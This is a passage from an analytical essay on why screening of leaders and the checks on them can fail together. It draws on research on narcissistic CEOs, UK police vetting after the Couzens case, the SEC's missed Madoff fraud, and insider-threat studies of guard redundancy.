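The researchers tried to show causation by using the average narcissism of the other chief executives in the industry as a stand-in variable. I doubt that this adds much, because their models also contain a separate term for each industry. For a fixed industry average, the average of everyone else falls whenever this chief executive's own score rises, so the stand-in may be little more than that score with the sign reversed. The simple correlation was 0.17, almost the same as the final estimate, and it seems safest to read the result as a correlation.

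More narcissistic chief executives also lost more managers, about 8% more for each standard deviation of narcissism. The chief executive's narcissism did not predict whether the managers who left were more or less narcissistic than those who stayed, so this does not look like an effort to remove narcissistic rivals. Junge and colleagues think chief executives dismiss some managers to show dominance, and others leave because they no longer find the chief executive charming. They cite research on teams in which narcissistic leaders quickly lost their appeal once people got to know them.

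If charm lasts for a few meetings and then fades, it will work on an interview panel but not on people who work closely with the leader. A board that meets the chief executive only at presentations is closer to the interview panel. Junge and colleagues suggest that narcissistic managers might similarly keep up appearances with directors because the two seldom meet, although the researchers doubt that this explains their own results.

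Narcissistic managers may also obstruct a narcissistic chief executive. Where the other managers scored low on narcissism, companies with more narcissistic chief executives had more extreme results, good or bad, relative to their industry. Where the other managers were highly narcissistic too, the relationship reversed. Junge and colleagues think that such managers push rival strategies and clash with the boss, so the company never commits fully to one plan. This resembles Publius's idea of ambition counteracting ambition, but the check is accidental, and the chief executive can sack the rivals.

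The evidence on financial controls and outside scrutiny is mixed. Junge and colleagues cite research linking narcissistic finance directors to weaker internal controls, more manipulation of earnings and more frequent corrections to published accounts. Combined with narcissistic chief executives' preference for narcissistic managers, this suggests a plausible route from a leader's personality to bad accounts, but the first step is weak, which weakens the whole route. Other work they cite found that narcissistic finance directors prefer more prestigious auditors, which could strengthen outside scrutiny. Some researchers link narcissistic chief executives to fraud, while others link them to less corporate misconduct.

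Junge and colleagues also list studies connecting narcissistic chief executives with more lawsuits, more dangerous product failures and, in work by Buyl, Boone and Wade (2019), slower recovery after crises. A capable outside monitor who doesn't owe the chief executive a job may therefore restrain them quite well. The self-promotion that gets these leaders through the interview may make them easier for a regulator or a court to notice. The shared-trait argument is much stronger for a friendly board than for checks in general.

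### What photographs and pay can measure

Zhu and Chen, and Tuggle and colleagues, inferred chief executives' narcissism from company records rather than personality tests. They used the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, how often the company's press releases used their name, and how far their pay exceeded that of other top executives. Junge and colleagues calculated an earlier version of this index for 147 chief executives, and it correlated with their own LinkedIn index at 0.54. An updated version correlated at 0.62. The two methods use completely different material but seem to be measuring something in common.

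Power might explain at least part of the link between a chief executive's narcissism score and an agreeable board. A chief executive who dominates a company can get the big photograph and the big pay gap that raise the score without being especially vain, and the same power could also bring in agreeable directors. Zhu and Chen scored directors with the same kind of index, using data from when those directors were chief executives themselves, so their result might partly mean that powerful chief executives recruit other powerful chief executives. Any officeholder has some influence over appointments, whatever their personality, and these methods can't fully separate that influence from narcissism.

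Researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business avoided the problem by asking long-time directors to assess the personalities of chief executives they had worked with closely. Hinks (2021), in *Companies with narcissistic CEOs have lower share prices but better governance*, reports that the directors considered almost one in five of these chief executives narcissists. As the title indicates, governance at those companies was better, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

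A board can have good formal governance and still have compliant directors, and the Stanford researchers ask whether narcissists are better at corporate "window dressing". Zhu and Chen's finding about diverse boards with matching personalities would fit that explanation. But if bad governance counts as evidence of capture and good governance as evidence of concealed capture, no result could count against the claim. The Stanford result should lower confidence that narcissists weaken boards. It also suggests that many directors know they are working with a narcissist and keep the leader on anyway.

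### From narcissists to malevolent people

If a single trait is the only thing that makes someone succeed with both evaluators and overseers, the correlation between the two kinds of success is the trait's correlation with one multiplied by its correlation with the other. Multiplying Babiak's figure for communication skills (0.33) by Junge's estimate for new managers (0.18) gives about 0.06, compared with a correlation of about 0.2 between the two failures in the invented example.

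The two figures are only a rough guide to scale, because they concern different people and different dark traits, and hiring a like-minded manager is very different from capturing a board. Still, these studies do not support the claim that charm makes the two defences fail together nearly every time.

Most of Babiak's managers had almost no psychopathic traits, and most narcissistic chief executives are not malevolent. A correlation across such a group mostly reflects the difference between people with few dark traits and people with some. Joint failure depends on a difference these studies mostly don't measure, between malevolent people who hide it well and those who hide it less well.

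The photograph index detects self-promotion, so a malevolent chief executive who cultivates a reputation for modesty, as Althaus and Baumann say many dictators did, would appear humble in the data.

### An impulsive candidate and a controlled one

Two candidates may be equally callous and equally good talkers, but one is impulsive and the other patient. The impulsive one can still do well in an interview. Babiak and colleagues found that, with the other groups of items held constant, antisocial behaviour was associated with slightly higher ratings for charisma and presentation. They suggest that a charming person's failure to follow rules can impress others. But this candidate is likely to have a history of arguments, unfinished jobs and perhaps a juvenile record, which a background check can find. If the candidate is appointed, the same habits would give directors a reason to act.

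A patient candidate has a cleaner record to show a screener. Replacing directors as their terms end and building up a stock of people who owe you favours both take years, so someone who can wait that long without losing their temper with the auditor is better placed to capture a board. I know of no study that tests this directly, but the argument requires only that patient people make fewer mistakes at both stages, not that they are more charming.

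The managers with the highest scores in Babiak's sample were almost certainly impulsive or antisocial rather than patient. Babiak scored 18 of the checklist's 20 items and scaled the total up to 40. A manager with full marks for charm, manipulation and callousness, and nothing for impulsivity or antisocial behaviour, would have scored about 18 out of 40. The patient sort, whom Althaus and Baumann fear most, would therefore have fallen short of the threshold of 30. So the best-known evidence of psychopaths in senior posts is about the clumsier sort, and it is unsettling that even some of them became vice-presidents.

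*Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* (Vergauwe, Hofmans and colleagues, 2021) partially tests whether control turns psychopathy into an advantage. The study compared several accounts of "successful psychopathy" using two samples of leader-subordinate pairs, one of 178 pairs and one of 668. Leaders rated their own psychopathy, and subordinates rated the leaders' performance and charisma. In one account, another personal characteristic, such as self-control, moderates how psychopathy shows itself. In another, successful psychopaths have a different mix of the component traits. The study found little support for the first account and repeated evidence that the components have different effects.

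This is evidence against the idea that self-control turns a psychopath into a brilliant leader, but the argument for correlated failure doesn't depend on that idea. If boldness or charm helps a little and impulsivity independently hurts a little, then malevolent people who are bold or charming and not very impulsive will do better than other malevolent people, both in interviews and with boards. However, subordinates' ratings are a poor measure of whether a leader has captured a board, and leaders who are good at hiding their traits may also have hidden them from the questionnaire.

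Babiak's correlations give some hope of catching the controlled candidate. The group of items covering charm, lying and manipulation had the strongest positive correlation with communication skills and the strongest negative correlation with being a team player. When Babiak and colleagues adjusted for the overlap between groups, only this one predicted worse ratings for responsibility and performance. Such charm seems to impress people who watch a candidate's presentations but not people who work with the candidate. Colleagues can misjudge a patient manipulator for years, but if the screen relied on them and the board heard from them directly, the two checks would at least not depend on the same first impression.

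## When one institution runs both the screening and the checks

A patient, charming person may get past both an interviewer and a board, but the two defences can also fail together because of the institution that runs them. If an organization vets its recruits and also investigates complaints about them, both jobs may rely on the same people, budget, culture or evidence. Even someone who isn't skilled at deception can then get past both.

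Screening and structural checks can fail together when one fault, such as a habit of disbelieving complainants, damages both. They can also fail together when each overseer relies on another's approval instead of checking for themselves.

A weakness shared by both defences could matter a great deal. In the invented example, only 9 of the 900 clumsy candidates got past both. In a lax organization where each defence failed against 30% of them, 81 would get past both, more than the 42 skilled candidates who did.

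### Vetting and misconduct in British policing

Police forces in England and Wales vet their own recruits and investigate many of the complaints about their own officers. In March 2021 Wayne Couzens, a serving officer in London's Metropolitan Police, kidnapped, raped and murdered Sarah Everard. The Home Secretary then asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine vetting and counter-corruption work, and it published *An inspection of vetting, misconduct, and misogyny in the police service* in 2022.

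The inspectors and a team of vetting experts reviewed 725 files on recruits and on officers moving between forces. In 68 cases they disagreed with the decision to clear the person. In another 63 they might have agreed if the force had explained its decision better or planned properly for the risk. That makes 131 doubtful decisions, or 18%. The inspectors had asked for files on people with past offences or other causes for concern, so this is not the rate for all recruits. It also doesn't measure the share of dangerous people that vetting missed, since someone with an old conviction may be harmless and a dangerous person may have a clean record.

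The inspectors also read 236 investigations into misogynistic or predatory behaviour by police officers and staff. They found shortcomings in 46, or almost 20%, often because officers had closed the case without investigating thoroughly. In ten cases an investigator concluded that there was a case to answer for gross misconduct, but a senior officer disagreed.

About a fifth of the work on each side was doubtful, but that doesn't show that the failures were correlated. To show that, you would need to know whether the forces with the worst vetting also had the worst investigations, and the fieldwork covered only eight forces. The connection between the two jobs is better evidence.

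In some forces, an applicant who failed vetting could appeal to a senior officer in the professional standards department, which also handles misconduct. One lenient officer could therefore weaken both vetting and the handling of misconduct. Two forces used panels instead, but these also sometimes overturned sound refusals.

Staffing also linked the screening to the checks. The government was paying for a large recruitment drive, with an annual target for each force, and the inspectors believed that the targets sometimes made forces more willing to accept risky applicants. A force that cleared someone despite a known concern could have supervised them more closely, but in many cases the reviewers found no sign that it had, and some forces lacked the staff to do so. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the forces had recently expanded their counter-corruption teams.

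Attitudes also mattered at both stages. In the cases the inspectors examined, forces that found potentially discriminatory or extremist comments on applicants' social media advised the applicants about future online posts instead of rejecting their applications. Some forces were similarly tolerant when they first assessed complaints, and treated possible gross misconduct as minor or as no misconduct at all.

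Shared evidence is probably the most damaging connection between the two. Suppose a woman reports a colleague for harassment and the force closes the case without speaking to the witnesses. The officer keeps his job, so a structural check has failed. Later he applies to another force, whose vetting unit asks for his misconduct history and learns only of a complaint that led to no action. One bad investigation has defeated both a check and a screen. The formula for joint failure assumed that luck at one stage doesn't carry over to the other, but here it does.

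The inspectors interviewed 42 people who had volunteered after an anonymous survey. In many cases, colleagues had reported the alleged perpetrator before, but the force had not taken the report seriously or investigated it properly. People who volunteer for such interviews have probably had worse experiences than most. Even proven misconduct might not reach the vetting unit, since some forces did not review an officer's clearance after a written warning, and routine renewal came only every seven or ten years.

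Little of this requires a skilled wrongdoer. In 2013 a court jailed a former Cleveland Police officer for 19 years for ten rapes and other offences. His colleagues had a crude nickname for the phone he kept at work to contact women, and he had handcuffed colleagues to a chair against their will. Some colleagues were indifferent, but his personality also helped protect him, because others found him manipulative and intimidating and were reluctant to challenge him.

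### Three forces and one officer

Couzens's career lasted nearly twenty years. According to BBC News' *Wayne Couzens*, Lady Elish Angiolini's independent inquiry found in 2024 that all three forces he had worked for had opportunities to stop him and failed to take them. The failures began with a vetting decision about debt and continued into the investigation of allegations. In the Metropolitan Police's *Response from the Commissioner to today's Angiolini Inquiry Report*, Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, accepted that there were long-standing flaws in deciding who is fit to be an officer and in pursuing corrupt officers.

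The three successive employers' screens were probably prone to the same failures, like the 27 programs that students wrote from a single specification. Forces vet under much the same national guidance, and each later employer depends on what the earlier ones recorded. Nobody had looked at much of the information together before the Angiolini Inquiry, which acknowledges that it had the benefit of hindsight.

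Better records might not have been enough. In *Failure to take abuse seriously empowers police perpetrators, says Commissioner* (2024), Domestic Abuse Commissioner Nicole Jacobs criticized the Met for saying that Couzens would have passed vetting even if the force had known of an allegation against him. If the Met was right, the weakness was in its standard for clearance.

Transfers between forces also provide evidence that the judgement depends on the institution. HMICFRS found cases in which one force had cleared an officer and another refused clearance on the same information, so the difference must have come from the people making the judgement.

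Differences of this kind make failures correlated even if every malevolent candidate is equally skilled. Suppose half of all forces miss 10% of such candidates and lose control of 10% of those they employ, while for the other half both figures are 50%. Both failure rates average 30%, and multiplying the averages gives a joint failure rate of 9%. The true rate is 1% in the good forces and 25% in the bad ones, or 13% overall. Eckhardt and Lee made the same argument about difficult inputs, but here the difficulty lies in the institution.

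In May 2023, HMICFRS wrote in its *Annex to Home Secretary's letter* that forces had undoubtedly improved but that some had not made acceptable progress on every recommendation. The inspectors had rapidly reviewed the forces' self-assessments and done some work to verify them, but had not carried out a full re-inspection. After Angiolini's report came out, BBC News (2024) asked her whether someone like Couzens could get a job as a police officer now. She said she could give no assurance that there weren't others like him already in the police. Vetting may have changed considerably since these judgements in 2023 and early 2024.

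### Borrowed trust and Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, also ran a secretive investment business that was a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities industry, failed to discover the fraud before Madoff confessed in December 2008. H. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General and internal watchdog, investigated why and summarized the results for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). He counted six substantive complaints about Madoff's business since 1992. One, which the SEC received in several versions, listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations but never checked with an independent third party that Madoff's trades had taken place.

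Madoff's investors did something like screening when they decided whether to trust him with their money, and the SEC was a structural check on what he did with it. The parallel is loose because he was not applying for an official post. Kotz found that hesitant investors were reassured because the SEC had examined Madoff and found no fraud, and that Madoff mentioned the examinations to win them over. According to The Washington Times (2009), Kotz told the senators that SEC staff had been "too trusting" and that many of them just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme. Madoff's reputation discouraged the SEC from looking hard, and his reputation then improved when it found nothing.

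The SEC's staff could also rely on the agency's own earlier work. In sworn testimony that the SEC released, a member of its enforcement staff recalled learning, soon after taking on the Madoff case, that examiners had looked at the same allegations the previous summer and had not referred their findings to enforcement. The lack of a referral was weaker evidence of Madoff's innocence than it might have seemed, because the New York examiners had mainly been looking for front-running, which means trading ahead of your own customers' orders. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), they closed the examination without finding out how he made his returns, and their supervisor later said he couldn't rule out that Madoff was doing something else illegal.

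Relying on an earlier reviewer is often sensible, because an honest examination that finds nothing is some evidence of innocence. But people remember the approval and forget what the examination covered, so repeated approvals add much less protection than they seem to. For example, if three reviewers who looked for themselves would each miss a certain fraud 20% of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. If the second and third reviewers instead accepted the previous approval half the time, all three would miss it 7.2% of the time, nine times as often.

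### How Madoff's standing affected the examiners

Madoff told the New York examiners he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options, which contradicted both press reports and the complaint that had prompted the examination. The examiners learned from Madoff, not from their colleagues, that a team from the SEC's Washington office was already examining him.

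The two offices then held a few conference calls. During one, according to Kotz's report as quoted in HuffPost's *Madoff Claimed He Was "On The Short List" To Be Next SEC*, a senior Washington examiner reminded the junior New York staff that Madoff was well connected and powerful. One of the New York staff took this as a concern about pushing him too hard. Madoff also dropped the names of senior SEC officials and claimed to be on the short list for chairman. Compliance Week notes that Kotz's report offers no support for the short-list claim. When the New York examiners wanted to visit the funds that channelled clients' money to Madoff, their supervisor told them not to, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit.

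Kotz found no financial or other improper connection that influenced the staff's work, and no evidence that senior officials had interfered. The staff's deference to Madoff had much the same effect as capture in the strict sense, although he did not control them. He was also evidently good at handling examiners, so we can't tell from his case how far a less skilled fraudster would have got on reputation alone.

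Nobody had completed the simple check of comparing Madoff's trade confirmations with the Depository Trust Company's records of which shares each firm holds. Outside consultants later did so for the SEC Office of Inspector General, using the records for 26 January 2005 and the confirmations Madoff had issued to one client fund. The confirmations showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies. The depository's records showed 90,200, about one share for every 400.

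SEC staff came close to this check several times. In 1992 they obtained depository records, but from Madoff instead of the depository. In 2003 they drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for his trading data but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review. In 2006 Madoff gave them his depository account number under questioning and thought it was "game over" (Insurance Journal, 2009), but nobody followed up.

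Several private firms considered the same warning signs and decided not to invest with Madoff, which shows that investors could avoid him without official powers. But only the SEC and a few other bodies could get the detailed trading records, so an investor who trusted the SEC was relying on one of the few organizations that could have confirmed the fraud. Madoff's auditor may also have reassured investors. Two of the complaints had questioned the auditor's independence, but neither examination team looked into that properly.

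### Measuring how often this happens

Inquiries examined Couzens and Madoff because the institutions around them had failed. A regulator that catches a fraudster after the first complaint doesn't prompt a similar inquiry. The two cases therefore show that shared weakness and borrowed trust exist, but not how common such failures are. The policing report also contains some evidence of screening and checks that worked. Its reviewers agreed with most of the clearances, although forces had supplied files on people with known offences or other concerns, and they thought most of the misconduct investigations were effective.

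Measuring shared weakness would require a sample of institutions chosen without regard to scandal. Outside reviewers could score random samples of vetting decisions and misconduct investigations from all 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales, without knowing which force each came from. If the forces that did badly on one also did badly on the other, that would be evidence of a shared weakness. But with only 43 forces, the study would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time.

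This would not show that running both jobs in one institution causes the problem. To show that, researchers would have to compare forces that combine the two with forces that split them between separate bodies, preferably during a reform that reached some forces earlier than others. Otherwise the comparison could mislead, because separate bodies may exist mostly where there has already been a scandal. Researchers would also need to count wrongdoing from sources outside the force, such as criminal convictions or anonymous surveys, because a force that investigates badly will record little misconduct.

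Borrowed trust would be easier to test by experiment. Researchers could give examiners a set of practice files, some containing a planted fraud, and tell half of the examiners that colleagues had already reviewed and closed the cases. If that half caught fewer frauds than the other half, the difference would measure how much they relied on the earlier approval.

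## Does screening make an organization careless about its checks?

Madoff's investors worried less because the SEC had already examined him. Directors who have thoroughly vetted a new chief executive may be reassured in the same way, and so ask fewer questions and commission fewer audits. The screening then weakens the checks, whatever the chief executive is like.

### Substitution and complacency

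Cutting back on oversight after careful hiring is sometimes reasonable. Substitution means deliberately putting less into one defence because the other is in place, as Mansbridge recommends when she advises voters to choose a representative well and then monitor less. Complacency means relaxing one defence in the mistaken belief that the other is sufficient, as when a board stops reading audit reports because "we only hire good people."

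Substitution and complacency look the same from outside, since both lead to less auditing. But a company that has substituted screening for audits has considered the tradeoff, which a complacent company has not, and can say roughly how many dangerous candidates it thinks its screen misses, why it dropped one audit and kept another, and what news would make it bring the dropped audit back.

Careful substitution can also go wrong if a company multiplies the average failure rates of screening and audits, gets too low an estimate of how often both fail, and cuts its audits as a result.

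### Employers who screen harder and watch less

The best statistical evidence of substitution comes from ordinary workplaces. Huang and Cappelli (2006), in *Employee Screening*, used a 1997 US Census Bureau survey of private workplaces with more than 20 employees. Managers rated, from 1 to 5, how much various attributes mattered when they hired production or front-line workers. Huang and Cappelli averaged the ratings for attitude, performance in previous jobs, communication skills, and community or extracurricular activities to measure how hard an employer screened for work ethic.

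Employers who scored higher had more of their staff in regular meetings about work problems and in self-managed teams. They also paid more, and their managers were more likely to rate workers as more productive than competitors' workers. Screening for cognitive ability did not produce the same pattern.

The survey didn't measure how closely anyone watched the workers. Huang and Cappelli treat meetings and teams as signs of light monitoring, because employees who organize their own work need less supervision. The number of workers per supervisor is closer to a measure of watching, though they warn that supervisors do other things too. This ratio gave weaker results, with no clear relationship to screening in a simple regression. After an adjustment for employers choosing screening and monitoring together, a relationship appeared only in manufacturing and in the full sample.

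Huang and Cappelli write in their summary that employers screen harder where teamwork makes monitoring difficult, but in their conclusion they link harder screening to less monitoring. If the work itself is hard to supervise, an employer may screen more without having relaxed its checks. An employer is substituting screening for monitoring only if it could monitor closely and chooses not to because it screens. A survey from a single year can't easily distinguish the two cases.

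Their mathematical model does describe substitution. The employer catches a shirking worker with probability *m* and then withholds the wage *w*. Hard work costs the worker an amount *c* in effort, and a conscientious worker who shirks feels guilt worth *g*. The worker values a wage at its square root, so working hard is better than shirking if:

> *m* × √*w* ≥ *c* − *g*

Lazy workers feel no guilt, so *g* is zero for them and an employer has to monitor them more closely or pay them more to make them work. The level of monitoring that costs the employer least overall is proportional to the square root of *c* − *g*. If guilt offsets three quarters of the cost of effort, an employer who hires only conscientious workers will monitor half as much as one who hires only lazy ones.

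Because real screens are imperfect, the model also covers employers who let some lazy people through. These employers monitor just enough to keep the conscientious workers from shirking. They accept that the lazy ones will always shirk, because closer monitoring would cost more than the lost work. This seems quite reasonable for effort. Each lazy worker only reduces output somewhat, and if the screen lets in more of them than expected, production falls and managers have a reason to look into it.

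The same reasoning does not hold for malevolent leaders. The damage done by a dictator or a fraudulent chief executive can extend beyond one person's output. Such leaders are also rare and try to conceal their actions, so an organization can relax its checks for ten years and see no sign of a mistake. By the time evidence appears, the leader may control the people who would act on it.

The model also predicts that lazy workers want to join firms that screen just as much as conscientious workers do, because those firms offer higher incomes and less monitoring. A company known for vetting its executives carefully and then leaving them alone might attract malevolent people who expect to pass the vetting. That would raise the skilled share of its malevolent candidates, so both defences would fail more often. Nobody seems to have tested this for leaders, and front-line workers in 1997 are very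 different from chief executives.

### Organizations that trust their own people

Intelligence agencies and nuclear facilities are a closer comparison, since one bad insider there can do great harm. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a collection of past failures for managers of nuclear sites, Bunn and Sagan (2014) write that diamond mines and casinos assume any employee may be a thief, and accept that some small thefts will happen despite screening and inspections. They contrast these with organizations that regard their staff as a "carefully screened elite". Such organizations tend to praise their staff's loyalty, partly to keep up morale, and managers can come to think that insider threats exist only in other institutions.

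According to Bunn and Sagan, the belief that people who have passed a background check won't cause trouble is "remarkably widespread." They don't cite a survey, so this is their judgement as experienced observers, but they do give examples that contradict the belief. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie detector tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee at a Russian plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. A better background check would probably not have stopped Smirnov, because there may have been nothing to find when the plant hired him.

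An organization is slow to learn that its trust is misplaced, because betrayals are rare. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017), Sagan says that insider threats may be unlikely on any given day but are highly likely over time. If the chance of an incident were one in 10,000 each day, an organization would have a 31% chance of at least one in ten years. Most organizations with that risk would still have no incident in that decade, and their managers could easily take this as proof that the vetting works.

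The best-known case in the guide is the murder of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. In June 1984 she sent troops against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar, and she and her family then received death threats. Her security service put more guards around her house, but the officer in charge later said they had been trying to stop an attack from outside. Other officials suggested keeping Sikh bodyguards on the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, saying she couldn't claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. On 31 October two Sikh guards killed her. Beant Singh was a long-standing bodyguard and her favourite, and Satwant Singh had only recently joined.

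Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for personal or political reasons. Gandhi's reason for doing so deserves more sympathy than this conclusion gives it. Nearly all the Sikhs who guarded her were presumably loyal, and moving them would have meant judging them all by their religion. Checks that apply to everyone avoid this problem because nobody has to decide which guards are suspect, though it isn't clear that any rule would have stopped two armed guards acting together. The case is also only partly comparable to that of a malevolent leader, because the guards were not officeholders and seem to have acted out of anger at the attack on the temple, not from a lifelong disregard for others.

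Checks can also be lax for reasons unrelated to trust. Bunn and Sagan describe an American army psychiatrist who for years defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors, and who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Every one of his evaluation reports was positive. The process for removing an officer was slow and cumbersome, the army was short of officers of his rank, and his detailed personal files stayed at each post and were destroyed when he moved on. These conditions could explain why his supervisors didn't act, even if they never believed that the army's screening had proved him safe. Anyone who blames a weak check on complacency needs to rule out such explanations first.

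### When more guards produce less security

Ten years earlier, Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, had warned against the obvious response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was to put more guards on American nuclear facilities. He argued that an extra layer of protection can make a system less safe. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explains Sagan's three mechanisms with everyday examples:

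- Common-mode failure means that one fault defeats every layer at once. An accident to a DC-10 airliner cut all of its redundant hydraulic lines because they ran through the same part of the fuselage. Among guards, the fault is an insider. If each guard had a 1% chance of secretly working for the attackers, a force of ten would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a force of twenty about 18%.
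- Shirking means that people check less carefully when they know others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004 apparently because of switches installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though he has no direct evidence.
- Overcompensation means taking more risks because the system seems safer, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. Even if some drivers do this, seat belts still save many lives, so compensation can use up part of a gain without cancelling it.

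Sagan was writing about adding more of one defence, whereas screening and structural checks are different kinds of defence. The two previous sections cover common-mode failure between them. Shirking applies here fairly easily, since directors may assume that the recruiters have already looked into anything worrying. Overcompensation is the most interesting of the three in the case of leaders, because an organization can become more exposed without cutting any audits. A board that is confident in its choice may give the person a longer contract or a larger budget, or make them chair of the board as well as chief executive.

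Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards affect each other's performance, but noted that no public data existed on how strong these effects were. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had supposed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness. Two guards are 84% effective together, but six are useless. Bunn instead supposed that each additional guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and is still about 70% effective with fifteen. With a multiplier of 0.95, effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond fifteen guards.

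Bunn thinks multiplying is more plausible than subtracting, because facilities around the world use large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't believe the extra ones are useless. This is a weak argument against Sagan, whose point is that such managers may be wrong. But Bunn is right about the broader objection that small changes in assumptions turn a harmful extra guard into a useful one, so an argument from first principles can't settle how many guards a facility should have.

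More people can also make new safeguards possible. A large guard force can require two people to be present whenever one insider could cause a catastrophe, and a single traitor matters much less among twenty guards than among five. A company with both recruiters and auditors can have the auditors review how the recruiters work.

Bunn also mentions that adding structural checks may weaken screening. Facilities that need many more guards quickly may do less thorough background checks and lower their standards, and interviews with guards at some American nuclear plants suggested that this happened after 2001. A new oversight body that recruits quickly might therefore hire the kind of person it is meant to catch.

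Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation. A country starts with fewer guards than it needs, and administrators hire more whenever they perceive a gap in security. Their perception lags several months behind the truth. According to Ghaffarzadegan, each mechanism did something different:

- Common-mode failure made the system backfire. Once the number of guards outgrew the managers' ability to control them, more infiltrators got in and security fell. Administrators saw the fall and hired still more guards.
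- Shirking on its own only wasted money. In combination with infiltration, it made the decline worse.
- Overcompensation did not cause a backfire on its own. But administrators kept opening new risky facilities whenever security looked good, until the system was so stretched that a few infiltrators could tip it into decline.

Ghaffarzadegan concludes that the simulation supports two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Because the simulation is built from those hypotheses, it can show what follows from them but not that real guards behave this way. The shirking result, for instance, depends on the assumption that each guard is only 55% as effective when there are twice as many as necessary, so doubling the force makes it only 10% more effective.

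When the managers' ability to control guards grew along with the number of guards, security reached the desired level and stayed there. A board that invests in better vetting could do something similar by increasing its oversight budget at least as fast as it expands the powers of the people it has vetted.

### Why complaints may seem less believable

Complacency could also make people take reports of wrongdoing less seriously. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reports six experiments on how people judge companies with diversity policies, training or awards. The participants were white people or men, groups that discrimination usually doesn't target. They thought companies with these schemes treated women or ethnic minorities more fairly, even when they saw evidence of unfair treatment. They also took discrimination claims against these companies less seriously and reacted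 more harshly to the people who made them.

If vetting works the same way, an employee who accuses a carefully vetted chief executive of cruelty will find it harder to get a hearing. Directors might reason that the investigators would have found something, so the complaint would need to be stronger to have the same effect. The people most likely to complain work closely with the chief executive, and the board badly needs their evidence.

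The analogy is limited because the participants were outsiders reading about a company, with no duty to investigate and nothing to lose if they were wrong. People from advantaged groups may also have their own reasons to believe that an employer is fair, which directors judging a chief executive need not share. And a diversity policy is weak evidence about how a particular manager behaved, while a background check is evidence about the person under suspicion, so some extra scepticism about complaints against people who have passed one is reasonable.

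How much a director can reasonably doubt a complaint about a vetted chief executive depends on the kind of person it describes. Suppose that 1% of all candidates are malevolent, with the same proportions of clumsy and skilled as in the invented example, and that the screen passes every harmless candidate. Passing the screen cuts the chance that a candidate is clumsily malevolent from 0.9% to 0.09%, but the chance of skilled malevolence only falls from 0.1% to 0.07%. So a director can fairly doubt a complaint that the chief executive has a long history of brawling and unpaid debts. But the vetting gives almost no reason to doubt a complaint that the chief executive is charming in public and systematically ruins subordinates in private.

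### How much relaxation cancels the gain

Nobody has measured how much organizations relax their checks when they screen candidates, so the table shows how much they would have to relax them to make screening useless. It uses the invented example's 1,000 malevolent candidates. Without a screen, structural checks would fail against 15% of them. The original example's screen misses 10% of the clumsy candidates and 70% of the skilled ones, and the weaker screen misses 40% and 90%.

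| | Original screen | Weaker screen |
|---|---|---|
| Malevolent candidates who pass | 16% | 45% |
| Joint failure, checks unchanged | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Joint failure, checks slightly relaxed | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| Joint failure, no checks | 16% | 45% |

The third row uses the relaxed checks from the invented example, which fail against 20% of clumsy officeholders and 70% of skilled ones.

An organization that installs the original screen and then abolishes its checks ends up at 16%, slightly worse than if it had kept the checks and never screened anyone. So the screen is about as good as the checks, and replacing the checks with it can at most save money.

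Short of that, the original screen can still help even if the organization becomes much more careless about its checks. If every skilled officeholder captured the checks, the clumsy ones would have to capture them 89% of the time, up from 10%, to cancel the benefit of screening.

The weaker screen leaves much less room for the checks to relax. With unchanged checks, joint failure is 9%, so screening prevents 6 of every 15 captures. If the checks fail five-thirds as often, with capture rates of 17% for the clumsy and 100% for the skilled, joint failure returns to 15%, erasing the gain. The slight relaxation in the table already cancels three quarters of that gain.

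An organization usually can't tell which of these screens it has, because it never learns how many malevolent people it let in. The organizations most tempted to relax their checks are those that think most highly of their vetting, and some of them will have the weaker kind of screen. Relaxing the checks means relying more on the screen, so it is safest to do so only after testing the screen against people who are trying to fool it.

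These figures cover only malevolent people, so they understate the harm of relaxing the checks. Boards and audits also catch chief executives who are incompetent or who became corrupt after taking the job. A screen for malevolence misses most of these people, so weaker checks leave the organization less protected against them too.

Suppose that out of 1,000 appointments an organization would appoint 10 malevolent people without a screen, and 50 others who would turn out badly for other reasons. Strong checks fail against 15% of each group. With the original screen and slightly relaxed checks, the expected number of malevolent leaders the checks fail to stop falls from 1.5 to about 0.7. But if the relaxed checks fail against 20% of the other group, the expected number of failures in that group rises from 7.5 to 10. Preventing about 0.8 failures of the first kind while adding 2.5 of the second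 is worthwhile only if a malevolent leader does at least three times as much damage as an incompetent or corrupt one. That may well be true for a head of government, but it is less obvious for a regional manager.

### Trusting the checks to hold

An organization that trusts its checks to contain a dangerous leader can also become careless about screening and appoint someone it has good reason to fear. The appointment of Adolf Hitler as German chancellor on 30 January 1933 is a notorious example.

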